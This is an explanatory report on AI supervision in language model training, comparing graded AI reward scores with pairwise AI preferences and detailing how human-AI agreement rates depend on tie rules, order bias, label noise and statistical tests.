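# Human-AI agreement as a yardstick for AI supervision: graded AI reward compared with pairwise AI preference

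## AI reward, AI preference and the reason for comparing them with human judgements

Developers train large language models partly on judgements of text quality. These judgements first came from people, but many now come from other language models, a practice called AI supervision. The model that gives the judgements is called the AI annotator, or the judge in studies of evaluation. Its judgements take two forms. An AI reward is a graded score for a single response, for instance from 1 to 10. An AI preference is a choice of the better of two responses shown together.

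Researchers often compare AI reward and AI preference by human-AI agreement, the share of response pairs for which the AI annotator's favoured response matches the human label. *Direct Advantage Regression* (He, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) reports higher agreement for AI reward than for AI preference. Both forms developed from a training method that relied only on human choices, which explains much of what they can and cannot express.

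### Training on human preferences

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) starts from a model that has learned to predict text and has then been trained on good example answers. Developers have the model write two responses to a prompt and ask a person which is better. They use many thousands of these choices to train a reward model, usually a language model whose final layer they have replaced so that it produces one number for any response. The model in training, called the policy, then writes new responses, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm makes the high-scoring ones more probable. A penalty for moving too far from the starting model makes the policy less likely to exploit flaws in the reward model.

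In *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a statistical survey of the field, Liu, Shi and Sun (2026) give two reasons for asking people to choose between responses instead of writing the ideal answer. Comparing two responses is much easier than writing a perfect one, and qualities such as politeness or harmlessness have no single correct response to imitate. But a choice is only a relative judgement. Lambert (2026) points out, in a textbook of the same title, that the chosen response need not be correct, only better than the alternative.

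Liu and colleagues illustrate the procedure with a pair from PRISM, a dataset of human feedback on many language models. A user asked who the South African president was. An older model, Flan-T5-XXL, answered "Jacob Zuma". GPT-4 named Cyril Ramaphosa, said this was correct as of its last update, and recommended checking a recent source. The human label marks GPT-4's answer as preferred.

A label like this is not yet a score. The usual bridge is the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons from 1952. It assumes that each response has a hidden score *r* and that the probability of choosing response A over response B depends only on the difference between their scores:

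$$P(A \text{ over } B) = \frac{e^{r_A}}{e^{r_A} + e^{r_B}} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_A - r_B)}}$$

Suppose 100 people judged the South African pair and 80 chose the Ramaphosa answer. The formula gives a probability of 0.8 when the two scores differ by ln(0.8/0.2), or about 1.39. Scores of 1.39 and 0 would fit, and so would 11.39 and 10, because adding the same number to both scores leaves their difference unchanged.

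Often only one annotator has labelled a pair, so there are no votes to count. The reward model has to learn from many pairs which features chosen texts tend to have. Training minimises the negative logarithm of the probability that the model assigns to the annotator's choice. If the model gives the Ramaphosa answer a probability of 0.8 and the annotator chose it, the loss is 0.22. If the annotator chose the Zuma answer, the loss is 1.61, and training changes the model more.

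Under the formula, pairwise data can identify only differences in reward, as Liu and colleagues note. If people split 80 to 20 over two dreadful answers and 80 to 20 over two excellent ones, both pairs produce the same data. Each comparison is also between answers to the same prompt, so the choices alone don't determine whether a score of 1.39 on a question about presidents means the same as 1.39 on a request for a poem.

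### Replacing the person with a language model

Yuntao Bai and colleagues at Anthropic introduced the term reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF) in *Constitutional AI*, published in December 2022. They changed one step of the pipeline, using a language model instead of crowdworkers to compare two responses for harmlessness. The model answered each comparison as a multiple-choice question, with a written principle in its prompt that defined what counted as better. People still provided the helpfulness labels, and the training of the reward model and the policy stayed the same.

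The Anthropic system mixed AI and human labels, so it left open whether AI labels could replace human ones entirely. Lee, Phatale and colleagues (2024) tested this directly in *RLAIF vs. RLHF*, a Google paper that first appeared in 2023. For summaries of Reddit posts, helpful dialogue and harmless dialogue, they trained one policy on human labels and another on labels from PaLM 2, Google's language model at the time, and had people compare the results.

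Low cost was a large part of the appeal of AI feedback. Lee and colleagues estimated that labelling one pair of summaries cost about $0.06 with GPT-4, against $0.67 with a commercial human labelling service. The gap has widened since. Lambert puts the cost of a single human preference in 2026 at a dollar or more, sometimes above ten dollars, and that of a judgement from a model such as GPT-4o at less than a cent. RLAIF has become a default method, but Lambert stresses that it has not replaced human data, and the mix of the two used to train the latest commercial models is not public. His rule of thumb is that human labels are noisy but have little bias, while AI labels have little noise but more bias. If he is right, an AI annotator will tend to repeat the same mistakes across a dataset instead of making errors that cancel out, which is a good reason to check its judgements against people's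 before training on them.

### One pair, judged both ways

For an AI preference, the annotator receives the question about the South African president and both answers, labelled 1 and 2, and has to choose the better one. Lee and colleagues used the annotator's probabilities for "1" and "2" as its next token (the unit of text that a language model produces at each step) rather than a written verdict. They rescaled the two probabilities to add up to one, then swapped the answers, asked again and averaged the results. If the Ramaphosa answer gets 0.9 when listed second and 0.7 when listed first, its final figure is 0.8.

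Swapping the two responses is meant to counter order bias, the tendency to choose a response because of its position in the prompt. In Lee and colleagues' test on summaries, the largest version of PaLM 2 favoured the same position after the swap in 18% of pairs, and the smallest in 56%.

For an AI reward, the annotator scores each answer in a separate prompt that shows only the question and that answer. If the Zuma answer gets 2 and the Ramaphosa answer gets 8, the scores imply the same choice as before. Neither answer can benefit from being shown first or second, because the two never appear together.

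Scores also hold information that a choice between two answers lacks. They show how far apart the answers are (8 against 2, or 8 against 7), whether they are equal (both get a 7), and whether both are poor (3 against 2). He and colleagues argue against training on binary choices because these discard what they call "preference margins and equivalences".

The absolute quality of each response matters most when the responses hardly differ. When Lee and colleagues had people evaluate their harmless-dialogue policies, many responses were equally safe, so ranking them made little sense. They instead asked the evaluators to mark each response as harmless or harmful on its own.

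Pairwise preference differs less from graded reward than it seems to, because an annotator can report more than which answer is better. Some judging prompts, including the one for the MT-Bench chat evaluation, allow a tie. An annotator can also give a probability, and under the Bradley-Terry model a probability of 0.8 that answer 2 is better corresponds to a score difference of 1.39. But this conversion assumes that a wider gap in quality makes the annotator more certain. An annotator could be quite sure that one answer is very slightly better, for example because the other has one more typo, and the formula would convert that certainty into a large score difference.

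Scoring also has drawbacks. The annotator scores each response separately, so it can miss a difference that would be obvious in a side-by-side comparison. It has to apply the scale consistently across prompts, and nothing in the procedure ensures this. On a ten-point scale, many pairs of responses that differ slightly will also get the same score.

The extra information may not help, either. Developers have long discarded it from human data. Lambert describes annotators who mark their preference on an eight-point scale, from much better to much worse, which developers then reduce to chosen and rejected before training. Meta's Llama 2 was an exception. Its reward model used the strength of the preference, so that a response rated 5 had to beat one rated 2 by a wider margin than one rated 4. The Llama 3 team dropped the margin because they saw diminishing improvements from it after scaling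 up. That experience concerns reward models trained on human labels, and AI scores used directly as rewards may behave differently, but it is still a reason not to assume that a richer signal is better.

### Scoring with the whole distribution

Lee and colleagues also tried scores, in a method they named direct-RLAIF, to avoid a practical problem with reward models. A reward model learns from responses that the policy wrote before reinforcement learning began. As training changes the policy, its new responses look less like those, and the reward model becomes what they call "stale". Direct-RLAIF replaces the reward model with a general-purpose language model, whose score for each new response during training is used as the reward.

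The scoring works like this:

1. The prompt asks for a rating from 1 to 10. For summaries, 1 meant "awful" and 10 a perfect summary. The post and the summary follow, and the prompt ends with "SCORE:".
2. The annotator's probability for each of the ten possible scores as the next token is read off and divided by their sum, so that the ten add up to one.
3. Each score is multiplied by its probability and the products are added, which gives the average score $s(y|x) = \sum_{i=1}^{10} i \, P(i|y,x)$ for response *y* to prompt *x*.
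4. The result is rescaled to lie between −1 and 1.

Suppose an annotator scores two summaries of the same post. For summary A, it assigns a probability of 0.2 to a score of 6, 0.5 to 7 and 0.3 to 8, which averages to 7.1. For summary B, it assigns 0.4 to 6, 0.5 to 7 and 0.1 to 8, which averages to 6.7. Linear rescaling turns these averages into rewards of about 0.36 and 0.27, so summary A's reward is slightly higher.

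The simpler way is to read the integer score from the text the annotator writes. If the annotator always writes the most probable token, both summaries get a 7, and the tie hides its mild leaning towards summary A.

*Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* (Wang, Zhang and Choi, 2025) measures how much this matters. It compares the average judgement with the single most probable one for four judges, GPT-4o and three much smaller models, on two collections of labelled response pairs. The average was more accurate in 92 of 120 cases, which covered both choices and scores. When the judges scored responses one at a time on the RewardBench collection, without first writing an explanation, the average raised accuracy from 84.0% to 88.0% for GPT-4o and from 72.2% to 79.3% for Llama-3.1-8B.

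Much of the difference comes from ties. In the same setting, on a nine-point scale, the single integer left 17% of pairs tied for GPT-4o and 35% for Llama-3.1-8B. On those tied pairs, the average still picked the right response 72% and 69% of the time, respectively, so it used information about which response was better that the integer discarded. Asking for an explanation before the score tends to undo the benefit. Wang and colleagues found that once a judge has reasoned to a verdict, it puts nearly all the probability on one number, which makes the average and the integer nearly the same.

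"AI reward" can therefore mean two different measurements, and the result of a comparison with AI preference may depend on which one the researchers used. The average also has a practical drawback, because computing it requires the annotator's token probabilities and not just its text. In direct-RLAIF, the annotator has to run throughout training, whereas preference labels need to be collected only once. Lee and colleagues used the smallest PaLM 2 model for this reason, and still reported that direct-RLAIF matched or outperformed the version with a reward model.

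Developers have since used graded AI scores more widely. Lambert reports that in late 2024 they began writing rubrics, which are lists of criteria for a particular prompt, and using a language model's scores against those criteria as rewards for tasks with no checkable answer.

### How agreement with people became the test

Lee and colleagues used a measure they called AI labeler alignment to choose between different ways of setting up an AI annotator. The annotator gives a probability for each response in a pair that people have already labelled, and the response with the higher probability counts as its choice. For example, 0.6 against 0.4 counts as choosing the first response. AI labeler alignment is the share of pairs where this choice matches the human label.

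With this measure they could compare prompts and models quickly. On summaries, a short instruction gave 76.1% agreement, and a detailed one that also asked for reasoning gave 78.0%. Replacing the largest PaLM 2 model with the smallest lowered agreement to 62.7%. They compared the 78% with an earlier estimate that human annotators agreed with one another on 73–77% of this dataset, and concluded that the AI annotator performed well in absolute terms. However, they tested it only on pairs where the human annotator had been highly confident. Such pairs are probably easier than average, so the comparison may overstate how well the AI annotator did.

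Zheng and colleagues, who created MT-Bench in 2023, also used agreement with humans as a yardstick and found that GPT-4 agreed with people about as often as people agreed with each other. *Auditing Safety Preference Supervision with Recorded Derivations* (2026) cites that result in its account of how language models came to label preferences. It also cites findings that model judges favour answers in certain positions, longer answers and their own writing, and that judges of harmfulness can perform close to chance on the unusual inputs of adversarial safety testing.

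Agreement with human labels is easy to measure, which helps explain why it caught on. The labels already exist, with some 92,000 comparisons in the summary dataset and more than 40,000 in each of Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness sets. Lee and colleagues used only 3,000 to 4,000 pairs per task, so a full test of one prompt costs at most $240 at their estimate of $0.06 a pair. Testing the same prompt by its effect on a trained model requires labelling a whole training set, fitting a reward model, running reinforcement learning and paying people to compare the outputs. Using agreement instead assumes that an annotator who agrees more with people will also produce a better policy, which Lee and colleagues offered as a hypothesis.

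Measuring agreement with human choices also lets researchers compare scores and pairwise choices directly. He and colleagues scored both responses in each pair and counted the one with the higher score as the annotator's choice. This conversion discards the margin between the scores and their level, so a pair with scores of 9 and 2 counts the same as a pair with 7 and 6, and two bad responses count the same as two good ones. Agreement therefore tests whether the scores put responses in the right order, but not the margins and levels that were the reason for asking for a score.

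## How agreement is calculated, and how the rules change the result

For choices, human-AI agreement is a simple count over the *N* pairs that people have labelled:

$$\text{agreement} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbb{1}\left[\text{AI choice}_i = \text{human choice}_i\right]$$

The term in brackets is 1 if the two choices match and 0 if they differ. The same formula works for scores if the higher-scored response is treated as the AI's choice, as He and colleagues do.

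Some pairs of responses give no clear choice to count. Two responses can get the same score, and an annotator that has to choose one may change its choice when their order is swapped. Researchers must decide how to handle these pairs, and their decision can affect the agreement rate more than any real difference between the annotators.

### Ties between scores

Suppose an annotator scores both responses in 1,000 pairs. It gives equal scores in 300 of them. In the other 700, the response that people preferred gets the higher score 525 times. There are three common ways to turn this into a percentage:

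- Drop the ties. Agreement is 525 out of 700, or 75%.
- Count each tie as half right. Agreement is 525 plus 150 out of 1,000, or 67.5%.
- Count each tie as wrong. Agreement is 525 out of 1,000, or 52.5%.

Another annotator might choose between the responses directly and match the human label in 71% of pairs. Although both annotators' judgements stay the same, its agreement rate is 4 percentage points lower than the scoring annotator's if the researcher drops ties, 3.5 points higher if the researcher counts ties as half right, and 18.5 points higher if the researcher counts them as wrong.

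Machine translation researchers faced this problem well before anyone used language models as judges. Deutsch, Foster and Freitag (2023), in *Ties Matter*, trace how the field's main yearly contest for automatic quality metrics has changed its treatment of ties. The contest used versions of Kendall's tau, which subtracts the number of wrongly ordered pairs from the number of correctly ordered ones and divides by a total. In 2010–2012 and again in 2017–2020, the organisers counted a tie in the metric's scores as wrong. In 2013 they dropped ties, and in 2014–2016 they included them in the total as neither right nor wrong, which amounts to half credit. The example above gives a tau of 0.05, 0.50 and 0.35 respectively under these three rules. Adding one to each tau and halving the result gives the three percentages again.

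Half credit is the easiest rule to defend. It gives the agreement an annotator would reach on average by breaking its ties with a coin toss, and a system that must pick one response has to break ties somehow. *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (Landesberg, 2026) tests GPT-5 scores on responses to 5,000 chatbot prompts. The scores ordered 67.6% of pairs correctly when ties were excluded, but agreement fell to 55.2%, not far above chance, when ties received half credit.

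Half credit is also fair when two responses are equally good. If the dataset forced people to choose between them, their labels are close to random, and any annotator can expect to match half of them. An annotator that recognises the responses as equal therefore scores no worse on average than one that guesses.

Counting ties as wrong lowers the agreement expected by chance below 50%. An annotator that picked whole-number scores from 1 to 10 at random would tie on 10% of pairs and reach only 45% agreement. The rule also penalises equal rewards as much as reversed ones, even though in training only reversed rewards favour the worse response.

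Dropping ties has the opposite problem, because it leaves out the pairs an annotator finds hardest to separate. Suppose the pairwise annotator with 71% agreement is right on 539 of the 700 pairs that received different scores and on 171 of the 300 that tied. On the 700 pairs, it reaches 77%, compared with 75% for the scoring annotator. A researcher who drops the ties for scores but keeps all 1,000 pairs for choices would still report the scoring annotator as ahead, 75% to 71%.

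Deutsch and colleagues demonstrated this in practice by rounding a strong translation metric's scores into a small number of equal-width buckets. Close scores became ties, and when all the translations of a sentence tied, the correlation for that sentence was undefined and was left out of the average. The metric's measured correlation with human scores rose by a large margin, although rounding had only removed information.

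Their solution is to count a tie as correct when people also call a tie. This makes sense for expert ratings of translations, where up to 53% of pairs were tied, mostly because neither translation had an error. Preference datasets that force a choice have no human ties to match.

### Order bias and the two presentation orders

An annotator without order bias gives the same verdict whichever response comes first. *Verbosity Bias in Preference Labeling by Large Language Models* (2023) states this as a condition on probabilities. If the annotator gives response A a 0.7 probability of being better when A comes first, it should give B a 0.3 probability when B comes first. Any other figure means position has affected the judgement.

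The size of the effect varies widely. *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) tested three small or inexpensive models on 1,120 pairs and found that swapping the answers produced inconsistent verdicts on 25% to 76% of them. The newest language models seem much steadier. *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* (Lukassen, Weisser and Silbersdorff, 2026) found that five models from 2026 hardly changed their verdicts after a swap. But all eight of the typed decision models it tested did change theirs. These are mostly language models adapted to return a probability for each allowed answer instead of text. *BayesJudge* (2026) also reports that Claude Haiku 4.5 had a strong bias toward the second of two summaries. Its verdicts conflicted between the two orders on 908 pairs, and on 794 of those it chose whichever summary came second. So order bias has to be checked for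 each annotator.

The usual precaution is to present every pair in both orders. Suppose the pairwise annotator from the earlier example is right in both orders on 600 pairs, wrong in both on 180, and reverses its verdict on the remaining 220. On a reversed pair it chooses the same position twice, so exactly one of its two verdicts matches the human label.

**Averaging the agreement rates.** He and colleagues calculate agreement once with the human-preferred response first and once with it second, then average the two rates. Let *c* be the share of pairs on which the annotator is right in both orders. Of the reversed pairs, let $s_1$ be the share of all pairs that it gets right only in the first order and $s_2$ the share that it gets right only in the second. The average is

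$$\frac{(c + s_1) + (c + s_2)}{2} = c + \frac{s_1 + s_2}{2}$$

Every reversed verdict therefore counts as half an agreement, as a tie does under the half-right rule. In the example, agreement is 60% plus half of 22%, or 71%.

An average can hide a lot of order bias. On He and colleagues' summaries, Llama-3.1-70B matched the human label in 27.5% of pairs when the preferred summary came first and in 93.8% when it came second. The average, about 61%, suggests a mediocre but usable annotator. If all its verdicts were valid choices, however, the model must have changed its choice on at least 66% of the pairs when the order was swapped. Each of those pairs counts as half correct, so together they contribute more than half of the 61 points. On the pairs where it chose the same summary both times, it must have agreed with people at least 82% of the time.

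**Averaging the probabilities.** Lee and colleagues average the annotator's probabilities over both response orders, which can settle a verdict that reverses when the responses are swapped. Suppose the human-preferred response gets 0.9 when it comes second and 0.4 when it comes first. The annotator has chosen the second position both times, but the average is 0.65, so the pair counts as right. Swapping the responses can't change this final verdict, because the average includes both orders.

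*The Format is the Filter* (2026) uses a small piece of algebra that shows why a reversed verdict can still be informative. The judge's verdict runs from +2, if the response in first place is much better, to −2, if the response in second place is much better. The algebra treats the verdict as the sum of a preference for a response, *q*, and a preference for a position, *b*. Swapping the responses changes the sign of *q* but not of *b*:

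$$v_{\text{original}} = q + b, \qquad v_{\text{swapped}} = -q + b$$

*q* is half the difference between the two verdicts, and *b* is half their sum. If a judge gives +2 and then +1 after the swap, it has favoured the first position both times. In this case *q* is 0.5, a mild preference for the response that originally came first, and *b* is 1.5. This calculation assumes that the steps on the scale are equal and that position adds the same amount each time. The second assumption fails near the ends of the scale because, for example, no verdict can go above +2.

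If averaging the probabilities settles 150 of the 220 reversed pairs correctly, the example annotator reaches 75% agreement instead of 71%. The annotator's judgements are the same, but averaging takes the strength of each one into account.

**Keeping only consistent pairs.** A researcher can also discard every pair on which the two verdicts conflict. The example annotator then scores 600 out of 780, or 77%. Like dropping ties, this probably removes harder pairs than it keeps. An annotator with a strong order bias can also score very well on the few pairs that remain.

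Some judging systems keep the conflicting pairs but count them as ties. *Judging the Judges* (2026) found that this significantly improved Gemini Flash, by 4.7 percentage points, but had smaller, uncertain effects on three other models. On the adversarial items of LLMBar, a test set for judges, counting conflicts as ties lowered every model's accuracy by 3 to 13 points because it replaced correct verdicts with ties.

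The two hypothetical annotators can now be compared under matching rules, with a reversed verdict treated like a tie.

| How undecided pairs count | Scores (300 ties) | Choices (220 reversed verdicts) |
|---|---|---|
| Left out | 75.0% | 76.9% |
| Half right | 67.5% | 71.0% |
| Wrong | 52.5% | 60.0% |

Choices have higher agreement than scores in every row. Scores have higher agreement only if the researcher applies different rules to each, for example by dropping tied scores but averaging the two agreement rates for choices. A study that averages those rates, as He and colleagues do, should therefore also give half credit to tied scores.

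Some verdicts change after a swap by chance, because many annotators choose their words partly at random. *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) measures this randomness with a flip rate, the share of repeated verdicts that differ from the most common one. If a judge is given an identical prompt ten times and picks A seven times, its flip rate is 30%. Lukassen and colleagues separate chance from order by sending each original prompt twice. They then subtract the share of verdicts that change on repetition from the share that change after the swap. An annotator that changes 12% of its verdicts after a swap and 4% on repetition has an order effect of about 8 percentage points.

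### Agreement beyond chance

Even an annotator that ignores the responses will match about half of the human choices. Cohen's kappa adjusts for this:

$$\kappa = \frac{P_o - P_e}{1 - P_e}$$

Here $P_o$ is the observed agreement and $P_e$ is the agreement expected if the annotator and the human chose independently, each picking the first or second response at their usual rate. If both choose the first response half the time, $P_e$ is 0.5. Agreement of 75% then gives a kappa of 0.50, halfway from chance to perfect agreement.

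With balanced pairs, kappa is twice the raw agreement minus one, so it ranks annotators in the same order as raw agreement. It is more useful when one label is much more common than the other. *BenGER* (2026), a benchmark of German legal reasoning, uses kappa to check whether a model and a human marker agree on which answers pass. If the marker passed 90% of answers and the model passed 90% at random, they would agree 82% of the time, but kappa would be zero.

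Kappa also treats ties differently from the three rules above. If ties count as a third verdict that people never used, the scoring annotator in the running example has an observed agreement of 0.525 and an expected agreement of 0.35, so its kappa is 0.27. The pairwise annotator with 71% agreement has a kappa of 0.42.

Kappa is useless when the human-preferred response always comes first. The annotator's agreement then equals the rate at which it chooses the first response, and so does the agreement expected by chance, so kappa is zero for any annotator that makes at least one mistake. Raw agreement is misleading too, because a bias towards the first position looks like accuracy. Lukassen and colleagues found this arrangement in CALM, a benchmark of judge biases, and shuffled its pairs so that the better response came first half the time.

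When people have also given scores, researchers can use a weighted kappa, which penalises large disagreements more than small ones. *Can LLMs Discover Scientific Laws in Real and Parallel Worlds?* (2026) uses quadratic weights, so a score two steps off is penalised four times as much as a score one step off. A weighted kappa would test the margins that pairwise agreement ignores, but datasets of human choices don't contain human scores.

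*LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (2026) lists at least nine statistics that medical studies have used to measure agreement between model and human judges, so a score of 0.75 in one study and 0.50 in another may reflect the same performance.

### Correlation and within-prompt agreement

Correlation is another common way to compare AI scores with human ones. Pearson's correlation measures how closely the two sets of scores follow a straight line, while Kendall's tau depends only on their order. *BenGER* notes that neither detects an annotator that marks everything two points too low, so the benchmark also reports the average size of the error. Pearson's correlation is also sensitive to outliers. In an example from Deutsch and colleagues, adding one extreme point to noisy data raises it to 0.99, while Kendall's tau is 0.82.

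Which responses the correlation compares matters more for training. Suppose people score two answers to an easy question 9 and 8, and two answers to a hard question 3 and 2. An annotator gives them 8 and 9, then 2 and 3. The Pearson correlation across all four answers is 0.95, yet for both questions the annotator prefers the answer that people scored lower. Its scores reflect which question tends to receive good answers, but its within-prompt agreement, meaning agreement on which response to the same prompt is better, is zero.

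Landesberg separates the two by splitting each score into the average for its prompt and the response's deviation from that average:

$$S_{x,i} = \mu_x + \varepsilon_{x,i}$$

Here *x* is the prompt and *i* the response. The overall correlation uses both parts, and the within-prompt correlation uses only the deviations. On the 5,000 chatbot prompts, GPT-5's scores had an overall correlation of 0.47 with the dataset's reference scores and a within-prompt correlation of 0.27. Differences between prompts accounted for 74% of the variation in GPT-5's scores and 81% of the variation in the reference scores.

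Many training methods need only the within-prompt part. The algorithm by He and colleagues, for example, generates several responses to a prompt and subtracts their average score from each response's score, which removes anything that raises or lowers all the scores by the same amount.

Human-AI agreement is in this respect a better measure than an overall correlation, because both responses in each pair answer the same prompt. It still depends heavily on which pairs the dataset contains. When Landesberg added deliberately unhelpful responses to the comparison, GPT-5's agreement on untied pairs rose from 67.6% to 88.2%, although GPT-5 had become no better at telling similar responses apart. A policy late in training often produces responses that are close in quality, so agreement on easy pairs may be a poor guide to how useful the annotator would be at that stage.

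### Errors in the human labels

Agreement also depends on how often the human labels are right. Suppose each pair has a truly better response. The annotator picks it at rate *a*, the human label marks it at rate *q*, and their errors are independent. The two agree when both are right, which happens at rate *aq*, and also when both are wrong, because a pair has only one wrong answer. This gives

$$\text{observed agreement} = aq + (1-a)(1-q) = (1-q) + a(2q-1)$$

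Suppose the labels are right 85% of the time. A perfect annotator would then have an observed agreement of 85%, one that is right on 80% of pairs would have 71% (0.68 + 0.03), and one that is right on 70% would have 64% (0.595 + 0.045). The 10-point gap in accuracy between the last two becomes a 7-point gap in observed agreement because the formula multiplies it by 2*q* − 1, which is 0.7.

Independent errors therefore shrink the gap in agreement between two annotators but leave the better one ahead, provided that the labels are right more than half the time. Shared errors can reverse the order. For example, suppose people mislabelled 150 of 1,000 pairs. Annotator A is right on 800 pairs, with errors unrelated to the human ones, and agrees with 71% of the labels. Annotator B is right on only 750, but it tends to make the same mistakes as people. It makes 80 of its 250 errors on the mislabelled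 pairs, where its wrong choice matches the wrong label. It is also right on 680 of the 850 correctly labelled pairs, so it agrees with 760 labels in total, or 76%. B's agreement is 5 points higher than A's, although its accuracy is 5 points lower.

Human and AI judges plausibly share some errors. Lukassen and colleagues cite evidence that fake references and rich formatting sway both. Shared errors are a particular concern when comparing scores with choices, because people usually made their labels by looking at two responses side by side. An AI annotator that works the same way might share more of their mistakes than one that scores each response alone. If so, those mistakes would inflate agreement for AI preference relative to AI reward. The bias could also favour AI reward, and agreement rates alone can't show which method it favours.

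The derivation also assumes that a correct answer exists and that people sometimes miss it. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) describes the usual form of this assumption, in which each pair has a stable preference probability and disagreement is noise around it. It also considers the alternative that labels shift with the rater's state. If two people disagree because they want different things from a response, there is no single value of *a* to recover.

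Researchers often judge whether an agreement rate is high by comparing it with the human ceiling, the agreement that another human annotator would reach with the same labels. *DeepSurvey* (2026), for example, reports an average kappa of 0.65 between its AI judge and human experts, compared with 0.70 between the experts. *Judge's Verdict* (2025) calls a judge human-like if its average kappa is within one standard deviation of the human average of 0.80, so a judge that agrees with people too much also falls outside the range.

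The word "ceiling" is misleading, because an annotator can exceed it. In the example above, another person who is also right 85% of the time, with independent errors, would agree with the labels 74.5% of the time (0.85² + 0.15²). That is within the 73–77% that Lee and colleagues used as their human benchmark for summaries. An annotator that is right more often than that person will exceed 74.5% agreement, up to a limit of 85%.

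The gap between the human ceiling and the theoretical limit grows when the reference is an average of many people's judgements. *Interpretable, Fairly Evaluated Automated L2 Speaking Assessment that Beats the Single-Human Ceiling* (Uehara, 2026) compared automated scores for recordings of English learners with the average ratings of about 80 people. A single rater's scores correlated with that average at 0.62. The automated scores correlated at 0.82, which was higher than the single rater but still well below the theoretical limit of 0.99.

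### Sampling error and paired tests

Even with perfect labels, 1,000 pairs give only an estimate. The standard error of an agreement rate *p* measured on *n* independent pairs is

$$\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

For 73% agreement on 1,000 pairs, the standard error is about 1.4 percentage points, which gives a 95% confidence interval of roughly 70% to 76%. If two annotators had each judged a separate set of 1,000 pairs, the standard error of the difference between their agreement rates would be about 2 points, so a gap of 3 points could easily be chance.

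Comparisons of AI reward and AI preference normally use the same pairs for both, so they need a paired test. Only the pairs on which one form is right and the other wrong help show which is better. Suppose that, out of 1,000 pairs, scores are right and choices wrong on 80, and the reverse is true on 50. The gap is 30 pairs, or 3 percentage points, with a standard error of about 1.1 points, so chance is an unlikely explanation. If the two counts were 215 and 185, the gap would still be 3 points, but the standard error would be 2 points and the result would be inconclusive. The two agreement rates could be the same in both cases, so a reader can't run this test from a table of percentages.

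With half credit for ties and reversed verdicts, each pair scores 0, 0.5 or 1 instead of just right or wrong, but Lukassen and colleagues' method for comparing two judges would still work. They randomly swap which judge gave which answer within each item, recalculate the gap between the judges, and repeat this 10,000 times to see how often chance alone produces a gap as large as the real one. An annotator that judges 1,000 pairs in both orders gives 2,000 verdicts, but the two verdicts on each pair are closely related. Treating all 2,000 as independent is a common mistake that would make the result look more certain than it is, and shuffling within items avoids it. Pairs from the same prompt are also related, so Landesberg resamples whole prompts when calculating confidence intervals.

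## The 2025 head-to-head comparison of scores and choices

The most direct comparison of AI reward and AI preference dates from April 2025, when He et al. introduced a training method called Direct Advantage Regression. It needs a score for every response, whereas the methods they wanted to improve on learned from choices between responses. They therefore checked whether scores or choices matched human labels more often. Scores did in every case they reported, and they concluded that AI reward is the better form of supervision.

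The results support the 2025 comparison's conclusion less strongly than they appear to. An unstated rule for ties and a confusingly worded prompt could account for much of the lead, and the figures for choices reflect both accurate judgements and a strong order bias.

### How the annotators judged each pair

The study's ten AI annotators were GPT-4, Llama-3.1-405B, and two models each from the Qwen2, Llama-3, Mistral and Gemma-2 families. The open models ranged from 7 billion to 405 billion parameters. The annotators judged 1,000 pairs of responses from each of three datasets: the Reddit summaries known as TL;DR, and Anthropic's Helpfulness and Harmlessness dialogues. A person had already marked the better response in each pair.

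The scoring and pairwise prompts for summaries begin with the same text of about 300 words, which explains what makes a summary coherent, accurate and complete. The scoring prompt then shows the Reddit post and one summary and asks for a score in the same format as Lee and colleagues' prompt. The pairwise prompt shows the post and both summaries, asks for a 1 or a 2, and ends with "Preferred Summary=". Neither prompt contains worked examples.

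Each annotator could write up to 256 tokens. He and colleagues set the temperature to zero, so the model always picked its most probable next token. A program then searched the text for the score or the choice. They describe this as a simplified version of direct-RLAIF. Because it uses one written score instead of averaging over all ten possible scores, it produces many more ties.

The higher score in each pair counted as the annotator's preference, and agreement for choices was the average over both orders.

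### Scores led in all 28 comparisons

The table shows seven of the ten annotators. Llama-3 has no harmlessness results because its safety training led to too many invalid answers.

| Annotator | TL;DR: scores | TL;DR: choices | Helpfulness: scores | Helpfulness: choices | Harmlessness: scores | Harmlessness: choices |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-7B | 67.32% | 65.74% | 72.10% | 66.42% | 61.86% | 61.40% |
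| Qwen2-72B | 74.97% | 71.35% | 73.25% | 71.15% | 73.89% | 67.19% |
| Llama-3-70B | 73.70% | 58.13% | 73.07% | 69.82% | – | – |
| Mixtral-8x7B | 75.86% | 67.76% | 72.35% | 68.59% | 72.13% | 51.22% |
| Gemma-2-27B | 74.84% | 68.45% | 72.44% | 67.37% | 74.44% | 68.93% |
| Llama-3.1-405B | 79.32% | 72.76% | 74.34% | 68.14% | 81.58% | 60.25% |
| GPT-4 | 76.12% | 72.91% | 73.81% | 73.67% | 79.08% | 55.64% |

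Scores lead choices by an average of 6.6 percentage points across all ten annotators. The average lead is 5.8 points on summaries, 3.5 on helpfulness and 11.3 on harmlessness. The smallest and largest leads both occur with GPT-4 as the annotator, at 0.14 points on helpfulness and 23.44 points on harmlessness.

Four very large gaps pull the average up. Three are on harmlessness, for GPT-4, Llama-3.1-405B and Mixtral, and the fourth is Llama-3-70B's on summaries. Without them, the average lead is 4.3 points.

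The five smallest gaps are under 2 points, which chance could produce with 1,000 pairs. A lead in all 28 comparisons would still be very unlikely by chance if the comparisons were independent. They aren't fully independent, because annotators tested on the same dataset share its human labels. Any flaw in the counting rule or the prompt would also affect many of the comparisons in the same direction.

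He and colleagues also claim that larger models consistently improve more at scoring than at choosing. Their table contains 11 comparisons between a smaller and a larger model of the same family on the same dataset. The gain is greater for scores in eight and for choices in three. In one of those three, moving from Qwen2-7B to Qwen2-72B on helpfulness raises agreement by 1.2 points for scores and 4.7 points for choices.

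### Why scores might be better

He and colleagues attribute the result to the length of the pairwise prompt, which contains two responses instead of one. Long inputs are harder for language models to use. As evidence, they report agreement by response order for eight of the ten annotators. On average, these eight agreed with people on 63.03% of pairs when the human-preferred response came first and 69.30% when it came second. The second response is closer to the final instruction, so an annotator that handles long text poorly might give it more weight.

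Order bias is a problem for anyone who trains on choices, but scores avoid it. A developer who asks for one choice per pair, with the responses in random order, can expect only the average of the two rates.

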